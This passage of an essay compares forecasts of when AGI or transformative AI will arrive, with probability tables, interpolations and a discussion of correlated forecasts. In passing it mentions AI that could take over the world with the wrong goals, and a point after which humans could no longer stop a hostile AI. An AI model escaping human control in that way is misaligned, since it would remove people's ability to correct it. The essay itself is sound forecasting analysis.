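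The $20 trillion threshold also assumes that AI costs about as much as the people it replaces. If it did the same work for a tenth of the price, $2 trillion would be enough, and revenue would reach that around the start of 2034 even with the 30% slowdown. Erdil defended the assumption by citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research that takes many steps. He therefore expected AI to need no less computing power than the brains of the workers it replaces, at least at first.

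He put the world's brains at roughly 10²⁵ operations a second in total and Nvidia's data-centre chips at 4 × 10²¹ in late 2024. Closing that gap would take a little over 11 doublings, or until spring 2036 at one doubling a year. Matching only the people who do remote work would take fewer. But 11 years of annual doubling would be hard for chip factories and power grids to support, and Erdil's 20-year projection already assumes spending of $10 trillion a year.

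### Whether AI research can speed up first

AI could get around these limits by improving its own software. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months while the stock of computing power at most doubled. He thought researchers' work is too messy to automate much earlier than other remote work, and that new ideas need experiments, which use computing power and real-world data.

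Critics argued that progress would surely suffer if everyone doing AI research thought 50 times more slowly, so it would be an odd coincidence if extra speed stopped helping at exactly the speed at which people happen to think. Erdil could reasonably reply that research needs both labor and computing power, so a shortage of either holds it up, but this doesn't establish how much room for improvement remains. One critic, who gave full automation of remote work within ten years a 65–70% chance, considered the disagreement with Erdil's 30% fairly small in practice.

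Evidence from November 2026 goes somewhat against Erdil, who did not expect a substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, part of the feedback has started earlier than he expected, though the speedup is still far short of tenfold.

### Ord's broad distribution

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. He thinks arguing over early versus late dates is a mistake. A confident forecaster has to assume that equally capable people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, although each side in a disagreement between peers is right about half the time. Many of these forecasters also give wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts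 at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave a 10% chance of a date after 2050.

Ord's own median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving in the five years from early 2026. Interpolating between these figures gives about 45% by the end of 2036. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

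His argument makes it hard to stay below ten percent. Someone whose own analysis gives 2%, but who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Ord's judgment is better, ends up at almost 13%. The argument is weakest in its choice of peers. Forecasters who talk to one another all the time may amount to only a few independent opinions, so a sceptic can reasonably give the group less weight than the same number of independent forecasters, but would need a better reason to give it almost none.

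### Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He would have gone lower than 3–10%, but he allowed for the possibility that his whole picture was wrong.

Benson-Tilsen argued that AGI needs several major ideas about intelligence, comparable to gradient descent or search, and that people probably don't have them all yet. He thought hiring more researchers would barely help, because deep thinkers have to find these ideas, often one after another. He therefore rejected the argument that AGI is unusually likely now because computing power is growing unusually fast, since it works only if every necessary input is growing, and he thought the supply of deep new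 ideas was not growing much.

Others told him that nothing seemed to stand in the way any more, or that only one component was missing, such as memory or self-play. He answered that a bridge doesn't stay up just because nobody can see what would make it fall. Self-play had worked in chess-like games, but he thought a child's play had far more structure than an agent's play against a copy of itself. Language models' concepts came mostly from their data and didn't change to fit new situations as a person's do. When a person talks fluently about a branch of mathematics, we can infer that she understands the objects involved, but he thought we couldn't infer this about a language model.

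His numbers fit this picture better than he claimed. He called them little more than guesses, but suggested that a proper model might begin with Erlang distributions, which describe the total wait for several steps that must happen in order. With a median of 2075, a single step gives about a 16% chance by the end of 2036, two equally hard steps give 7%, and three give 3%. So his range follows from his median if at least two big ideas are missing. Excluding the years before 2027 hardly changes the results for two or three steps.

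In 2025 he debated the question with Abram Demski, another AI researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski began by arguing that models had gone from writing like schoolchildren to writing like graduate students, and that it would be odd if they stopped there. Benson-Tilsen replied that people wrote the training data, which is a good reason to expect progress to stop near human level. Demski conceded the point but noted that companies had already changed their methods twice, adding training on human ratings and then training on problems with checkable answers. He argued that researchers who fail to make AI more capable can try again, and that they need to succeed only at the skills that let AI take over the research.

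Demski also disputed that the technology is inherently slow to learn. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained models on roughly the amount of language a person learns from, and some reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That is encouraging, though GPT-2 fell far short of a competent adult. Demski admitted that his median estimate moved between single-digit years and decades depending on whom he had talked to last.

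### Bouchard's one in five thousand

In *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard gave a much lower forecast, putting the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%. Three weeks later, Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2034 at well under 0.02%. The argument starts from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. After imitating human games, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. A professional needs 23 years of practice, on a generous estimate, so people learn the game over 2,500 times faster.

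Bouchard gave five reasons why larger training runs can't make up for this:

- Scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already have would take five times the world's yearly electricity, by a calculation of Ord's.
- AI can't learn from video nearly as well as it learns from text.
- For many skills there is hardly any data. Therapists rarely record sessions, for example, and business deals happen behind closed doors.
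- Real work keeps changing, so a skill learned from old data soon fails.
- Language models generalise so poorly that, after trillions of words, none had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or technical field.

The electricity calculation is a serious objection to one way of improving models, but Ord, who made it, still has a median forecast of 2038. The claim about new ideas no longer holds, because AI models in METR's training contest found speedups that are small but new, and that work. The points about scarce data and changing conditions have held up better.

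Even if all five were right, they would show only that current methods won't be enough. Bouchard acknowledged that nobody knows when researchers will solve the remaining problems, and that it could be soon or take more than a century. But a 0.02% chance over nine years implies a median wait of more than 30,000 years if the hazard is constant. Someone who has no idea when the problems will be solved can't be that sure about the next nine years. Bouchard considered moving towards other people's forecasts but rejected that as herding. Herding is a fair reason not to copy a number, but it doesn't justify near certainty that everyone else is wrong.

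A commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* reached a similar figure more simply, arguing that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any one of them is far below 1%. Unlike Davidson's method, which has its own omissions, this argument treats a decade in which thousands of people are trying to build superintelligence the same as any other.

### Messy work in 2026

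Benchmarks still leave out much of what people do at work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) mentions findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Researchers have tried to measure the gap between clean and messy work with simulated vending machines, a group of models that organises live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes these experiments and lists the gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

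Estimates of AI's everyday usefulness vary nearly as much. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, an estimate METR thought was too low, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April put it at four times as fast on average.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research takes the gap seriously and still expects early dates. During 2025 he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised it to a little under 30%. He also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some easily checked programming tasks that take a person years. His probability would be much higher if he thought such programming was the same as research. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts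 earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Late medians and low probabilities

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Published probability | Implied by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | April 2025 | all remote work | 30% by 2035, 50% by 2045 | about 33% |
| Ord | early 2026 | transformative AI | 20% within five years, 50% by 2038 | about 45% |
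| Greenblatt | 2026 | all AI research | just under 30% by the end of 2028 | more than 30% |
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AGI | 3–10% within 10–15 years, 50% by about 2075 | about 3–10% |
| Bouchard | November 2025 | AGI | under 0.02% by the end of 2034 | far below 1% |

In this group, a median in the 2040s therefore comes with a probability of at least ten percent by the mid-2030s. Erdil would have to be far more certain of his date to fall below that. The two low figures come from people who think AI research is missing something fundamental, and only Benson-Tilsen's allows enough for the possibility of being wrong.

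Benson-Tilsen's forecast is defensible for AGI, but it doesn't settle the question about transformative AI. By AGI he meant a system that can figure out how to figure things out, as people do, and he said that a narrower AI could also transform the world, for instance by discovering how to build things atom by atom. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI, but still gave about a 20% chance, with no deadline, that they would lead to a transformative technology or a catastrophe. If narrower AI has even a 5% chance of transforming the world by 2036, independently of AGI, then the middle of Benson-Tilsen's range, 6.5% for AGI, becomes about 11% for transformative AI.

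## The forecasts compared at one date and by definition

Benson-Tilsen's figure rises above ten percent if narrower AI also counts as transformative. The other forecasts depend just as much on the definition, so the table groups them by what AI would have to do by the end of 2036. It leaves out the probability that older forecasts gave to years that have now passed, so Davidson's 8% appears as about 4%. The table also omits Karnofsky's own estimate because it drew on several of the others.

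In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gave AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* multiplies the chances of ten steps, including cheap robots and a huge expansion of chip production. The result is very sensitive to the chance given to each step. If each step had a 63% chance, the product would be about 1%, but raising each to 79% would make it about 10%.

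| What AI must do | Forecast | Made | By the end of 2036 | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass set tests | Metaculus, general AI | October 2026 | 75% | published |
| | Samotsvety | January 2023 | 34% | interpolated |
| | Superforecasters, "advanced AI" | 2022 | 7% | interpolated |
| Do cognitive work | Epoch's Direct Approach | 2023 | just under 60% | interpolated |
| | Astral Codex Ten, 90% of knowledge jobs | June 2026 | 55% | interpolated |
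| | Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | November 2026 | more than 35–65% | published for 2027 only |
| | Erdil, all remote work | April 2025 | about 30% | interpolated |
| | Cotra, biological anchors as revised | 2022 | 28% | published, then adjusted |
| | Forecasting Research Institute panel, AGI | spring 2026 | 9–15% | interpolated |
| | AI researchers, an AI researcher's job | 2023 | about 5% | interpolated |
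| | Davidson's priors, AGI | 2021 | about 4% | published, then adjusted |
| | Benson-Tilsen, AGI | 2023 | 3–10% | interpolated |
| | Bouchard, AGI | November 2025 | far below 1% | extrapolated |
| Do all work | AI researchers, every task (HLMI) | 2023 and 2024 | 23–30% | interpolated |
| | AI researchers, every occupation | 2023 and 2024 | 7–9% | interpolated |
| | Superforecasters, AI that replaces labor | winter 2022–23 | 4% | interpolated |
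| | Product of ten steps | 2023 | under 1% | implied by the 2043 figure |
| Raise growth or speed up science | Ord | early 2026 | 45% | interpolated |
| | Roodman's extrapolation, 30% growth | 2020 | below 10% | interpolated, then adjusted |
| | Metaculus on Caplan's bet, 30% growth | December 2024 | at most about 9% | interpolated |
| | Superforecasters, 15% growth | winter 2022–23 | under 4% | implied by the 2070 figure |
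| | Economists, growth | 2025–26 | none | absent |
| | Bond yields | – | none | absent |

Only Metaculus, Cotra and Davidson published a figure for 2036 itself. Differences of two or three points elsewhere in the table mean very little.

### Which forecasts contradict each other

AI that does all work must also do all remote work, so a forecaster who gives remote work 30% by some date can't consistently give all work more than 30% by the same date. Other definitions are less strictly ordered. AI could automate every remote job without being able to assemble the model car that Metaculus requires, and it could speed up economic growth without being able to do every job.

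Many of the large gaps in the table therefore reflect different definitions of transformative AI rather than disagreement. One person could, without contradiction, give 75% to the Metaculus tests, 30% to remote work, 9% to every occupation and 4% to explosive growth.

Other gaps reflect real disagreement. The surveyed researchers gave a 23–30% chance to machines that do every task more cheaply than people, while the institute's panel gave 9–15% to AI that does most non-physical tasks at up to five times the human cost. The panel's event is easier to achieve, so its probability should be higher. Part of the difference may come from the requirement that panelists agree that AGI exists, but somebody who trusts the researchers' figure should still reject the panel's.

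The researchers also contradict themselves on a narrower question. According to 80,000 Hours, their median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. But respondents who gave probabilities for the same two intervals put the chance that AI could do *every task*, including AI research, at 10% and 30%. The 5% forecast for 2033 also conflicts with Lifland and colleagues, who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

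*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* does not resolve the survey's best-known contradiction, its later date for automating every occupation than for HLMI. It says that automating every occupation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make it a different event from HLMI, but AI Impacts asked only about feasibility.

The superforecasters of 2022 and the Metaculus forecasters of 2026 gave different forecasts for nearly the same tests, but the Metaculus forecasters had seen four more years of AI progress. Benson-Tilsen and Bouchard disagree in substance with Lifland and colleagues, because AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would presumably need the ideas that Benson-Tilsen thinks are missing.

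Some of the high figures are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Alexander assumes no nuclear war and no international pause. Yet Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop AI. If every such pause came before AGI and lasted past 2036, his 55% would fall to 33%. That is a low estimate, because he expects humans to lose that ability some time after AGI, so a pause could also come after AGI.

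### From capability to economic effect

Suppose a capability has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, spread evenly over ten years at four percentage points a year. If its economic effect follows immediately, the effect also has a 40% chance of arriving by then. If the effect takes five years to follow, the capability must arrive by the end of 2031, and the chance drops to 20%. The chance falls below 10% only if the delay is longer than seven and a half years.

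Nobody knows the delay, so it needs a distribution of its own. If G(x) is the chance that the delay is no longer than *x* years, then

P = 0.04 × ∫₀¹⁰ G(x) dx

Alexander published such a distribution for the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gave the gap a 25% chance of being under three years and a 50% chance of being under ten. Joining those points with straight lines gives an integral of 3.0, so P is 12%.

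| Delay | Capability 20% by 2036 | Capability 40% by 2036 | Capability 75% by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| Five years | 10% | 20% | 38% |
| Alexander's distribution | 6% | 12% | 23% |
| Ten years | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On his distribution, a capability must have about a one-in-three chance for its effect to have a ten percent chance. His own forecast puts more of the probability in the early years and gives about a 21% chance that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2036. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s.

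His ten-year median is a rough guess. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' revenue did at the same stage. Regulation could lengthen the gap, though he thinks it has delayed even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years. He also points out that AGI could do much of the work of installing itself, which no computer could. If AGI would spread faster in the scenarios where it arrives early, 12% is too low.

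Erdil's medians for automating remote work and for faster American growth are 10 to 15 years apart. This gap doesn't rule out such growth by 2036 from AI that doesn't exist yet, as a fixed delay of that length would, because the actual delay could be shorter.

How much of this applies to Karnofsky's claim depends on whether the transformation must be complete by 2036 or, as Muehlhauser suggested, only more or less locked in. If it only has to be locked in, the capability forecasts are closer to the claim than the growth forecasts are. Alexander's gap between AGI and the point where humans could no longer stop a hostile AI has the same quartile and median as his diffusion gap, so counting only that point as lock-in gives 12% again.

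### Forecasts that share evidence

Ten forecasts above ten percent would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* equally accurate forecasts is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but there are many reasons to think it is high.

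Some forecasters borrow conclusions directly from others. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Lifland also helped lead Samotsvety, so the forecasts from Samotsvety, the AI Futures Project and Alexander have a good deal in common. Epoch AI noted that judgment-based forecasts may already include the results of explicit models, so combining the two can count the same argument twice.

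Other forecasts share measurements. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because METR had revised its test set. By August the team had three methods for predicting when an automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave him basically the same answer. But he chose the inputs to all of them, and for one he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. The team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

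In November, Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of their full model to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The central dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Nearly all of these methods use data from one company, Anthropic, either METR's estimate of its recent acceleration or the company's own reports of how much work AI does there. An error in that data would move most of the dates together. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how others, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also changed their forecasts after METR's report.

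The compute models overlap too, since Epoch AI built the Direct Approach and also supplied the data that Crox used to check Cotra's assumptions. Erdil's forecast is more independent because it starts from Nvidia's revenue, so his 30% supports a figure above ten percent better than another forecast from METR's data would.

The low figures are no more independent. Three come from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and two from the researchers who gave HLMI 23–30%. Benson-Tilsen and Bouchard worked separately, but their forecasts both depend on the judgment that current AI lacks something fundamental.

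### The low forecasts after two cuts

Of the 21 rows with a number, 11 are below ten percent, counting Benson-Tilsen's range. Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs would add to that count, as would three smaller models in Epoch AI's review. Those three are based on research insights, brain emulation and past shifts in growth, and interpolation gives roughly 4–7% by 2036 for them.

Removing forecasts made before 2023 makes sense because many forecasters changed their minds after ChatGPT was released. The superforecasters' follow-up survey ended in early 2023, but they had formed their views during the tournament, so it belongs with the older forecasts. The cut removes five low rows (Davidson's, Roodman's and the superforecasters' three) and Cotra's 28%, leaving 15 rows, six of them below ten percent.

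Excluding older forecasts with a 2023 cutoff does not remove forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he found that his own forecasts were too slow as well. Superforecasters seem to have adjusted since 2022. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

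Keeping only capability milestones removes Ord's 45% and the forecast based on Caplan's bet. Five low rows remain out of 13:

- AI researchers on every occupation, 7–9%
- AI researchers on an AI researcher's job, about 5%
- Benson-Tilsen on AGI, 3–10%
- the product of ten steps, under 1%
- Bouchard on AGI, far below 1%

The estimate that multiplies the probabilities of ten steps only partly belongs there, because it requires factories and power stations as well as a capable system. Moving the first cutoff to the start of 2024 would leave only Bouchard and the newer survey's answer of about 9% to the question about all occupations.

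Adamczewski preferred to pool the researchers' answers to both questions, which would add a sixth entry, probably slightly under ten percent. But the two questions are nearly the same and their answers are incompatible. The pooled figure is close to ten percent because it combines an answer well above ten percent with one below it.
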